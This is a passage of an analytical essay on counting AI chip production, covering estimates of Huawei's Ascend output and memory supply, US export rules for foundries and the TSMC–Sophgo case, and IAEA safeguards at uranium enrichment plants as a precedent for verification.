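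If SMIC used a tenth of this capacity for 910C dies and about 77 fit on a wafer, a total capacity of 20,000 wafers a month and a yield of 18% would give enough dies for about 165,000 chips a year. With 45,000 wafers a month and a yield of 34%, there would be enough for about 700,000. The differences in capacity and yield alone produce a range almost as wide as the gap between the Commerce Department's and SemiAnalysis's estimates, even with no disagreement about the share of capacity SMIC gives to Huawei.

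Huawei's decision to use TSMC is a good reason to doubt that SMIC's early output was large. In The Wire China, the chip-policy researcher Lennart Heim asks why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could produce that many chips itself. The argument is weaker for SMIC's later output. Patel and colleagues agree that Huawei depended on TSMC's dies in 2024 and 2025, but they still expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025.

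### Why the 2026 forecasts changed

By September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought memory was the main limit on Huawei's chip production. They estimated that China had obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million Huawei 910C chips, and expected these to run out around the end of the year. They forecast that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

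Epoch AI's later estimate for chips with Chinese-made HBM is similar, at 240,000. But Epoch expects three other sources of memory to bring the total to 1.5 million:

| Memory | Chip | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that isn't HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM still in stock | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
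| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

The largest change came from the chip's design. Judging by the 950PR's low bandwidth and a purported photograph of its package, Epoch thinks the chip uses something like LPDDR, a cheaper memory common in phones. Patel and colleagues had mentioned LPDDR as an option but considered it unsuitable for the most demanding AI work. Huawei apparently accepted the slower memory and aimed the chip at a stage of running AI models that needs less bandwidth. A limit calculated from HBM supply would miss all 750,000 of these chips, so inspectors can't assume that every AI chip needs HBM.

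The estimate for stored HBM is also fragile, because it is a small difference between two large numbers and a modest error in either can halve it. Epoch assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks and that 80% of its packages worked. Subtracting the memory used in late 2024 and 2025 leaves enough for 280,000 910Cs. That figure would fall to about 150,000 if Huawei had received 70% of the stacks and rise to 410,000 if it had received 90%. Changing the packaging yield by ten percentage points has the same effect.

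Epoch then adds 150,000 chips to this total because it thinks Huawei used smuggled HBM for some of its 2025 production, leaving an equal amount of its stock unused. It infers the smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls the estimate "highly speculative".

Estimates of Chinese-made HBM supply depend on how one reads a forecast. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch takes 30,000 to be the rate in December 2026, not the average for the year, and allows five months for a wafer to become a finished chip. These two choices cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 chip output using Chinese-made HBM by a factor of four.

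The estimates also disagree about memory, despite their similar chip counts. At four stacks each, Epoch's 240,000 chips contain just under a million stacks, about half of what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make. Part of the gap comes from packaging losses and from Epoch's assumption that a quarter of CXMT's HBM goes to other designers.

Epoch notes that its total of 1.5 million chips closely matches the Wall Street Journal's, but this is weak evidence that Huawei will make that many. Half of Epoch's total is Huawei's reported target of 750,000 for the 950PR, and the Journal's figure also comes from people who know Huawei's plans. The breakdowns also differ, with the Journal giving 750,000 for the Ascend 950 as a whole and Epoch giving 750,000 for the PR version plus 320,000 for the DT.

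### What difference do published accounts make?

Outside estimates are most accurate when a company reports its sales of AI chips. For Nvidia, Epoch's estimates were within 2% for the total and 15% for each generation. Published accounts don't help much when they don't record the chips as sales, as with Amazon, where the error was almost 80%. For Huawei, even the estimates of past output differ by a factor of four, and no company figure is available to check them against. According to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, Huawei said in 2026 that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, but gave no numbers. Nvidia's chief executive has put his company's share of that market at zero, so Huawei's claim could be true at almost any level of production.

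Some Chinese companies disclose more. Cambricon, a smaller designer, states in its annual report how many units it produced and sold, and Epoch bases its 2025 estimate on those figures. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, and analysts should be able to check that target against its next report. SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM* describes CXMT's preparations for a stock-market listing, which may make the company easier to track, though its accounts would be of little use unless they separated HBM from ordinary memory.

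Estimates for Huawei are off by a much larger percentage than estimates for Nvidia, but an error for Nvidia can involve more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million will be equivalent to 23 million. A 4% error in the Nvidia estimate would represent about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output. Inspectors could remove most of that error if they had access to Nvidia's and TSMC's records.

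## What must chip makers already check and report?

TSMC's records would remove most of the guesswork from these estimates, because TSMC knows how many dies it makes and which company ordered them. But the company that orders a die may be a front for someone else, which is how Huawei got the TSMC dies in its Ascend chips. Within three months of the discovery, the US government changed what foundries have to check.

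### The Sophgo case

In October 2024, TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI accelerators and found an Ascend 910B processor that TSMC had made. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department, according to Taipei Times (2024). Huawei had been on a US trade restriction list since 2019.

The order had come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied any direct business links with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*. But two unnamed people later told Reuters that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC, according to TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip*.

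Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei now had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million. At about 77 dies per wafer, even 2 million would have taken at least 26,000 wafers. TSMC must have had records of all those wafers, so an inspector checking its output at the time could have found every die accounted for, with Sophgo listed as the customer.

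A foundry can't tell from a design who developed it or who will use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. But the article argues that this die should have made TSMC suspicious anyway, because it had tens of billions of transistors and came from a little-known company. That seems fair. TSMC has since become more careful, and in early 2025 it dropped another customer, Singapore-based PowerAIR, after an internal investigation.

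In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the American investigation, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip*. The law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine would imply sales of at least $500 million, or $170 to $250 per die. No settlement seems to have been made public since. The US put Sophgo on its trade blacklist, according to Tweakers' *Reuters*.

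Such cases can take years to settle. The American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million for using its Korean subsidiary to send ion implanters, a type of chip-making machine, to a blacklisted Chinese customer. According to Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026), the penalty was the maximum the law allowed. The last shipments were in July 2022, about three and a half years before the settlement.

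### Which dies must a foundry treat as AI chips?

The United States restricts exports of AI chips mainly by their "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, which is enough to restrict it. A score of 1,600 is also enough if the chip scores at least 5.92 per square millimetre of advanced logic.

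Foundries have trouble checking this. Their contracts may forbid them from analysing a customer's design file, and it's hard to work out performance from the file. Before 2025, American guidance was to treat products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as suspicious. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company build them into a restricted product.

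The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore based its new rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), on things that factories can check. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. Foundries and outside packaging companies must now presume that any logic chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres if it is made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or if it has non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon.

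This presumption covers phone and PC processors too, so the rule provides three ways to overcome it:

1. An approved or authorised designer can state, in a datasheet for example, that the chip's performance is below the limits.
2. The foundry can package the chip itself, outside Macau and a group of restricted countries that includes China, and attest that the package has few enough transistors.
3. An approved packaging company can package the chip and make the same attestation.

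If none of these applies, the foundry has to follow the licensing rules for restricted AI chips. The January text required a licence for exports to any country, though the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the licence requirement in February 2025. Chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres escape these controls if they score below 4,800, but the presumption includes the words "for data centres", so the foundry can't simply assume that a modest chip is for consumers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, a law firm's guide to the rule, stresses this point.

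BIS initially listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Other designers could count as authorised if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no parent company in a restricted country, and agreed to give information to the foundry, which would pass it on to BIS. Sophgo, as a Chinese company, would not have qualified, so TSMC would have needed a transistor attestation to treat Sophgo's dies as unrestricted.

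### Counting transistors

The foundry or packager can estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the most transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre. At an illustrative density of 100 million per square millimetre, Huawei's 137 mm² phone die would count as 13.7 billion transistors and a 665 mm² Ascend die as 66.5 billion. This method usually overestimates the count because designers don't fill the whole die. In borderline cases, the company may use the design file for a better estimate.

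The packager must add up the transistors in all the advanced logic dies in the finished package. Two dies with 20 billion transistors each would exceed a limit of 30 billion, even though each die is below it. The table shows the limits under the rule.

| Year of export | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | below 30 billion | below 30 billion |
| 2027 | below 30 billion | below 35 billion |
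| 2028 | below 30 billion | no higher limit stated |
| 2029 onwards | below 30 billion | below 40 billion |

Through the end of 2026, the transistor limit is the same whether or not a package contains HBM. From January 2027, a package with 33 billion transistors can pass if the packager attests that it contains no HBM. There is no figure for 2028 in the text, which looks like a drafting mistake.

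These limits don't depend on the process node, so they apply to smaller dies as processes improve. A 300 mm² die reaches 30 billion transistors at a density of 100 million per square millimetre, while a 150 mm² die reaches the same count at 200 million.

BIS initially approved 24 packaging companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASE and Amkor. They attest to what is inside a type of package, but not to how many packages they made. An inspector would most want to compare the number of dies that leave a foundry with the number that a packaging plant uses, but the rule doesn't require anyone to do this.

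The first route is the weakest of the three because it relies on the designer's own claims. A front company in Taiwan with a respectable history and a false datasheet might still get its dies made. The restrictions on who qualifies as a designer make this harder, but the foundry has no duty to test the finished chip.

### What reaches the Commerce Department?

Foundries must send BIS a quarterly report on the advanced chips they make for authorised designers. Each report names the designer, lists the products and gives the quantity sold that quarter. BIS chose to collect these reports from foundries because only a few companies can make such chips, which is also the main argument for production accounting.

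The foundry must also complete a questionnaire about the customer, covering, for example, whether the company has no website, whether it is ordering more chips than its size would suggest, and whether the final destination is a freight forwarder (a firm that only arranges transport). If any answer is yes, the foundry must resolve the concern before going ahead. BIS expected its new reporting and application requirements to produce 1,704 submissions and take a total of 385 hours, or about 14 minutes each, so this is a much lighter check than an audit.

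But foundries do not have to report chips made for approved designers, which include all four large designers. The government therefore has a mandatory quarterly count for companies it knows less well, but not for the companies that buy most AI chips. The rule makes sense as a way to catch another Sophgo, but it can't produce a total count of AI chips. BIS says it may impose reporting requirements on approved companies that raise security concerns, so it has at least considered wider reporting.

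The reports will probably cover even fewer designers over time, because foundries can stop reporting a designer's quantities once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves it. Under the original rule, authorised designers would have lost their open-ended status on 13 April 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved this date to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer awaiting approval can count as authorised only for 180 days after applying. A company that applies on the last day would keep the status until 29 June 2027.

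Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, said the extension preserved the status quo for designers in allied countries, according to S&P Global. BIS estimated the extension would lead to 20 more approved designers.

The application for approval could be more useful to an inspectorate than the quarterly reports. Applicants must list the advanced chips they expect to design or package, with their technical specifications and intended uses. Inspectors would need a list of AI chip designs to sort wafers at a fab, and they could start with this one. Applicants must also agree to on-site reviews by American officials. These requirements were still in the regulations on 6 August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes them. However, BIS chose the first approved companies itself, so most of the largest chip makers never had to make these commitments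 through an application.

### HBM before and after packaging

A Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) rule that took effect on 2 December 2024 created a separate export control for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Companies had until 31 December to comply with most of the rule, according to the bureau's *New BIS License Type C71* (2024), and Chinese buyers were stockpiling HBM that month.

The control covers HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack. An 11 by 11 mm stack of HBM3E with a bandwidth of 1,200 gigabytes per second provides about 10 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, five times the limit. An older stack of the same size would be restricted if its bandwidth exceeded 242 gigabytes per second.

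Korean memory falls under this American rule because the United States claims authority over certain foreign products made with American technology, software or equipment. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that adding HBM to the list of restricted chips brought foreign-made stacks under these provisions. SK hynix and Samsung therefore need a licence or an exception to send restricted stacks to China. They don't need one under this control to send the same stacks to TSMC in Taiwan, so licence records would cover only a small part of the world's HBM deliveries.

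Once TSMC packages HBM with a processor, the HBM control no longer applies if the package's main function is processing. BIS instead judges the package as a chip, by its processing performance. The HBM control specifically includes HBM attached to a logic die that serves as its control interface, so a memory maker can't avoid it by citing the base die in a stack.

This prevents the same memory from needing two licences, but it makes memory harder to track. A shipment of 100,000 H200s contains about 14 million gigabytes of HBM, none of which would appear in a record of licensed HBM exports. An inspector would have to add the memory inside finished chips to the memory shipped as separate stacks. The rule may also leave a loophole for packages that combine a weak processor with a lot of HBM, if someone can later remove the memory. The seller would have to argue that the package was mainly a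 processor.

BIS also tightened the controls on equipment for factories that make advanced DRAM. Since January 2025, its definition of an advanced DRAM die has included any die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias. The definition also covers dies that hold more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, but SK hynix's HBM3 holds only 0.16. Counting vias is a good way for inspectors to recognise an unstacked die meant for HBM.

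### The conditions for selling H200s to China

The clearest attempt to link exports to factory capacity came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed how it reviews applications for licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Until then, BIS had presumed it would refuse them. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers each application individually if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both meet these limits.

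The change applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that exports from other countries still face a presumption of refusal. To qualify, an H200 packaged in Taiwan would therefore have to enter the United States before going to China. On 14 January, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips.

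An exporter has to tell the government how many units of the chip it has already shipped to customers in the United States for use there. It must also certify, with supporting data, that:

- exports to China won't delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips
- making chips for China won't take foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States

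The second condition is hard to verify because it depends on what the foundry would otherwise have made. Nvidia can show its orders and delivery times, but TSMC decides how to allocate its lines and has other customers. The condition is easy to meet for chips that already exist, such as the older H200s in Nvidia's stock. It matters more if Nvidia orders new wafers for the Chinese market.

It also covers foundry capacity but doesn't mention memory, which has recently been the tighter limit on AI chips. By capacity, the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for about 73,000 B200s, before packaging losses. A memory shortage would matter only under the first condition, if it delayed American customers' orders.

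The legal text also limits the total processing performance exported to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for the same product, counted from when the product first went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to customers in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Because the limit is cumulative, it wouldn't fall if American customers switched from the H200 to newer chips.

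The introduction to the rule describes the limit differently, as 50% of shipments. The two versions are equivalent for a single model but could differ if BIS applied the limit to two models together. Suppose a company had sold a million units each of two chips, one scoring 16,000 and the other 8,000. A limit of half the units would let it export a million of the stronger chip, while a limit of half the performance would allow only 750,000.

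An independent laboratory based in the United States, with no financial interest in the exporter or the buyer, must also test every shipment before it leaves. The lab chooses a sample from each batch and confirms that the chips don't exceed the performance stated in the application. This is the most independent physical check in any of these rules, but it doesn't require the lab to count the chips.

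### Why these rules don't amount to a production count

There appears to have been no official proposal since September 2026 to make factories report their total AI chip output or let inspectors verify it. BIS could partly achieve this by extending the existing quarterly reports to cover Nvidia and the other approved designers. TSMC would already have the figures.

Even then, the count would cover only companies on which the United States can enforce its rules in practice. TSMC and SK hynix have reason to accept rules based on their use of American technology because they need American equipment and customers. SMIC has little reason to report how many dies it makes for Huawei inside China. The reports also go only to the Commerce Department, so other governments can't use them to verify production. If China agreed to limit its own chips in exchange for American limits, it would have no way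 to check TSMC's deliveries to Nvidia.

The figures also come from the companies themselves. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" parts of the H200 certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule doesn't require officials to visit a fab or compare its wafer records with memory deliveries. A foundry could hide production by leaving it out of the report, or could report the right quantity under the wrong name because its customer deceived it. TechInsights found the Sophgo dies by opening a finished product, after more than 2 million of the dies had left the factory.

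## How do inspectors account for uranium at an enrichment plant?

The American export rules mostly leave chip makers to report on themselves. In the nuclear industry, since 1962, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have compared owners' records with the material on site. These checks are called safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, member states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes.

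Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share by heating uranium hexafluoride (UF6) into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, collect near the wall, so the gas near the centre has a slightly higher share of uranium-235. One centrifuge makes little difference, so operators connect many into a cascade. Natural uranium goes in as feed, and the cascade separates it into an enriched product and depleted tails.

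The industry measures a plant's capacity in separative work, which depends on how much uranium the plant enriches and how far it enriches it. According to Boyer's *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (2014), a set of lecture slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, it takes about 5.4 tonnes of separative work (tSWU) to turn natural uranium into 90% uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, but only 2.0 tSWU when starting from 3.5% reactor fuel. Enriching uranium to reactor grade is therefore nearly two-thirds of the separative work needed to make uranium for a weapon.

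### Three ways to cheat

Boyer lists three violations that inspectors try to detect:

- diverting declared uranium from the plant
- enriching uranium beyond the declared level, possibly to weapons grade
- bringing in undeclared uranium, enriching it to the normal level and taking it away again

The third would help a state with a small secret plant, because the plant could start from reactor-grade uranium and would have much less enrichment left to do.

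The IAEA sets its detection goals in significant quantities, which the *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, this is 25 kg of uranium-235. For low-enriched uranium it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because someone would still have to enrich it further. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month for unirradiated highly enriched uranium and within a year for low-enriched uranium.

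The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued that the significant quantities for weapons-usable material should be about eight times smaller, according to *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. That would reduce the threshold for highly enriched uranium from 25 kg to about 3 kg. The threshold for low-enriched uranium, 75 kg of uranium-235, is also more than a weapon would require. By Boyer's numbers, enriching that amount from 3.5% to 90% could yield nearly 70 kg of uranium-235, which is more than two and a half significant quantities of highly enriched uranium.

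### From the drawings to the first count

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind under the treaty, must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build, authorise or modify an enrichment plant, according to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019). Inspectors later visit to check that the building matches the drawings.

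The agency uses the design to divide the plant into material balance areas, which are zones where it can measure everything that enters or leaves and, when necessary, everything inside. Boyer's typical plant has one area for storage and another for processing, which includes the cascade halls. A state can ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out without studying the process.

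The operator keeps a ledger for each area, recording the total uranium and the uranium-235 in every batch. At least once a year, according to Boyer, the operator takes a full physical inventory and inspectors verify it. Depending on the plant's size, inspectors may also make 11 monthly visits between inventories to check uranium as it arrives and leaves. The operator holds feed before using it, and product and tails before shipping them, so that inspectors can measure them. The IAEA also compares each shipment with the receiver's records.

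### Weighing and sampling cylinders

Uranium enters and leaves the plant in steel cylinders. A full product cylinder holds about 2.2 tonnes of UF6, going by the stock figures in Boyer's slides. At 4% enrichment, it contains about 60 kg of uranium-235, so two missing cylinders would contain more than a significant quantity.

Inspectors weigh cylinders on their own equipment or on the operator's scales, which they test with a known weight. The measured weight is accurate to within 1 to 5 kg. But an operator could replace enriched uranium with the same weight of tails, so inspectors also need to measure the enrichment. A radiation detector held against the cylinder can do this with an uncertainty of 5% to 25%. Inspectors can reduce the uncertainty to between 0.1% and 0.5% by taking a small sample and sending it to a laboratory.

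The IAEA has a good basis for judging how accurately its instruments can measure, because it keeps more than 30 years of its own measurements paired with the values that states declared. It uses these data to set its *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022).

Measuring every cylinder this carefully would take too long, so inspectors choose a random sample. The IAEA's formula for the sample size is:

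cylinders to check = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of cylinders, D is the smallest number an operator would have to tamper with to obtain a significant quantity, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. The formula assumes inspectors will recognise a tampered cylinder if they measure it. The table shows the result for 100 cylinders, each containing 60 kg of uranium-235, when inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting the theft of 75 kg.

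| Uranium-235 missing per tampered cylinder | Cylinders tampered with | Cylinders to check |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 kg | 2 | 69 |
| 6 kg (10%) | 13 | 17 |
| 1.2 kg (2%) | 63 | 4 |

If an operator empties two cylinders, inspectors have to check many cylinders to be likely to find one of them, but almost any instrument would show that it was empty. If the operator instead takes a little from each of 63 cylinders, inspectors can find an altered one by checking only a few. But if the operator has topped them up with tails, only laboratory analysis is precise enough to detect the 2% loss. Inspectors therefore make many quick measurements and a few precise ones.

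### The material balance

After the annual inventory, the operator closes the books with a material balance. Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the difference between the stock that the records predict and the stock that the operator measures:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 2,000 kg of uranium-235, receives 12,760 kg and ships 12,700 kg. Its closing stock should be 2,060 kg according to the books. If the operator measures only 2,040 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 20 kg.

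At a site where the material stays in countable items, such as most reactors, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. An enrichment plant handles uranium as a gas, and every measured weight and concentration has some error, so the IAEA expects the plant's MUF to differ from zero even when everyone is honest. The MUF can also be negative, which means the operator appears to have gained uranium.

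Whether 20 kg matters depends on the standard deviation of MUF, written σMUF. It describes how far measurement error alone is likely to shift the result, and the agency calculates it by combining the uncertainties in all four terms. If nothing is missing and the estimate of σMUF is right, MUF will fall within two standard deviations of zero about 95% of the time and within three about 99.7% of the time. Taking more measurements reduces random error but not systematic error, such as the error from a scale that always reads slightly low.

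An operator could exploit this uncertainty by taking uranium and letting the loss appear in the MUF, hoping inspectors will blame measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF". The operator's records remain truthful, so checking them against the cylinders reveals nothing. An operator who falsifies the records can make the MUF zero, but then at least some cylinders won't match their records, and sampling may find them. An operator could also cover the gap by exaggerating losses to waste, if nobody checks those losses.

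### How much could go missing?

Boyer's example for reactor fuel uses 43.6 kg of uranium-235 in the feed for every 3.42 tSWU. At that rate, a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tSWU a year takes in about 12,760 kg of uranium-235. For enrichment plants, the IAEA's 2001 glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 0.2% of throughput when closing a balance:

12,760 kg × 0.002 = 25.5 kg

This is one standard deviation, about a third of a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. Three standard deviations come to 76.5 kg, just over one significant quantity.

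The table applies the same 0.2% to plants of different sizes. The smallest is Boyer's 2014 model of Iran's plant at Natanz, with 8,856 centrifuges. The last column shows the chance that an annual balance would raise an alarm if 75 kg were missing. The calculation assumes normally distributed errors and an alarm threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, which the IAEA uses as an example.

| Plant capacity | Uranium-235 fed per year | σMUF | Chance of detecting a 75 kg loss |
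|---|---|---|---|
| 9 tSWU (Natanz model) | 188 kg | 0.4 kg | almost 100% |
| 1,000 tSWU | 12,760 kg | 25.5 kg | 73% |
| 4,000 tSWU | 51,000 kg | 102 kg | 6% |

The significant quantity stays the same as plants grow, but the error grows with throughput. To restore the 73% chance at the largest plant, the operator would have to cut the uncertainty of the whole balance to 0.05%, which is lower than a single laboratory analysis normally achieves.

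The balance is even less likely to detect a loss if the operator makes highly enriched uranium. If 25 kg of uranium-235 left the 1,000 tSWU plant in that form, the loss would be about one standard deviation, and the annual balance would have only about a 9% chance of raising an alarm.

An annual balance may also come far too late. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser find that if the operator of a 4,000 tSWU-a-year plant reconfigured one 500 tSWU unit, the plant could make 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable uranium a month. Boyer's figures give a similar result. The unit does about 42 tSWU of work in a month, enough for about 21 significant quantities if it starts with uranium enriched to 3.5%.

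More accurate measurements would not help inspectors detect undeclared feed. If an operator brings in an unrecorded cylinder and removes all the resulting product and tails before the inventory, the declared uranium still balances.

### Between the counts

Seals and cameras reduce how much inspectors have to remeasure. After verifying a cylinder, inspectors can seal it and check the seal for tampering at the next visit. Cameras record whether anyone has moved material between visits. The IAEA calls this containment and surveillance, and uses it to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material has been. If a camera fails, inspectors may have to measure the stock again. Seals and cameras help mainly against the diversion of declared uranium, though a well-placed camera might also record an undeclared cylinder arriving.

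To detect enrichment beyond the declared level, the agency can fit monitors to the pipes that carry gas out of the cascades. A detector picks up gamma rays from the uranium-235, and a pressure reading shows how much gas is in the pipe. Together they give the enrichment while the plant is running, so inspectors don't have to wait for a cylinder to fill. In 2014, Boyer described these monitors as still in development, along with load cells that continuously weigh the cylinders attached to the plant. The load cells are more useful for detecting undeclared feed, because its enrichment can be normal. If the cylinders at the feed stations lose more weight than the declared feed explains, the operator is processing undeclared feed.

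Inspectors can also enter the cascade halls at short notice. For plants below 1,000 tSWU a year, Boyer gives 4 to 12 unannounced visits annually, at random times. Inspectors look for new pipes, extra feed points or cascades connected in an undeclared way. The operator must let them in within two hours, which leaves very little time to undo such changes. The operator may cover sensitive parts of the centrifuges under procedures agreed in advance.

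These visits can still miss a short violation. If inspectors come on 12 random days a year and an operator misuses the plant for one month, the chance that at least one visit falls in that month is about 65%, or about 29% with four visits a year. At a plant the size of the one Goldston and colleagues describe, a month is long enough to make material for many weapons, so the pipe monitors have to cover the days between visits. Inspectors have more time at smaller plants. Boyer estimated in 2014 that Natanz would need 117 days to turn its low-enriched stock into one significant quantity at 91%. Going from 3.5% to about 19% would take 104 of those days, and the last step, from 61% to 91%, would take only two.

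Finally, inspectors wipe surfaces in the plant with clean cloths and send these swipes to laboratories, which look for uranium particles. Small amounts of material escape when operators connect cylinders and pipes, and the particles keep the enrichment of the gas they came from. A particle of 60% uranium in a plant declared to make 5% fuel would be hard to explain. The particles remain after the operator has removed the material. However, a swipe doesn't show how much uranium the plant made, and a particle may have arrived on contaminated equipment. Boyer warns inspectors to avoid contaminating samples and to learn the history of the site. Swipes also do little to reveal undeclared feed enriched to the usual level, because its particles look like those from declared production.

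### Counting centrifuge parts in Iran

The measures so far apply to uranium and the plants that process it. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers also let the IAEA monitor Iran's production of centrifuges. For 20 years, the agency was to use cameras and seals to track the manufacture of rotor tubes, the cylinders that spin, and bellows, the flexible joints that connect them. Inspectors could then compare the number of parts made with the number of centrifuges at declared plants and look for any that were missing. This is the closest precedent for verifying a military limit by monitoring the means of production.

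The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later began to withdraw its cooperation. By November 2021, Iran had been withholding recordings from the agency's cameras for months, according to Radio Farda (2021). It had also refused inspectors access to a workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj, near Tehran, which a small drone had attacked that June. Iran said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the IAEA's cameras, and the agency firmly denied that they had. The Wall Street Journal reported that production at Karaj had resumed, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that the agency couldn't say whether the workshop was running.

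In June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras. The agency later said it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and could not restore it. Putting the cameras back would let inspectors count new parts, but they still could not know whether Iran had shown them every part it made while the cameras were gone.

Inspectors also lost track of the uranium itself after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. Before the attacks, they had worked at Iranian sites almost every day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to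 implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026), but in June 2026 the agency still couldn't give the stockpile's size, composition or location. The IAEA told its members that month that it had lost continuity of knowledge of all the previously declared material at the affected sites, as Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?* reports.

The agency's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, describes no improvement. Asharq Al-Awsat quotes the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, as writing that more than a year had passed since the agency lost continuity of knowledge about the highly enriched stock. The agency also can't locate about 8,600 kg of low-enriched uranium. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant but none of the bombed facilities.

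Even the first step of safeguards has failed at one plant. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but bombing began that day. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran still hasn't let them in or shown them the design. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any uranium.

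Iran says it can't discuss resuming inspections while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation" but maintains that Iran can't suspend its safeguards agreement. The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026.

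### The record at declared plants

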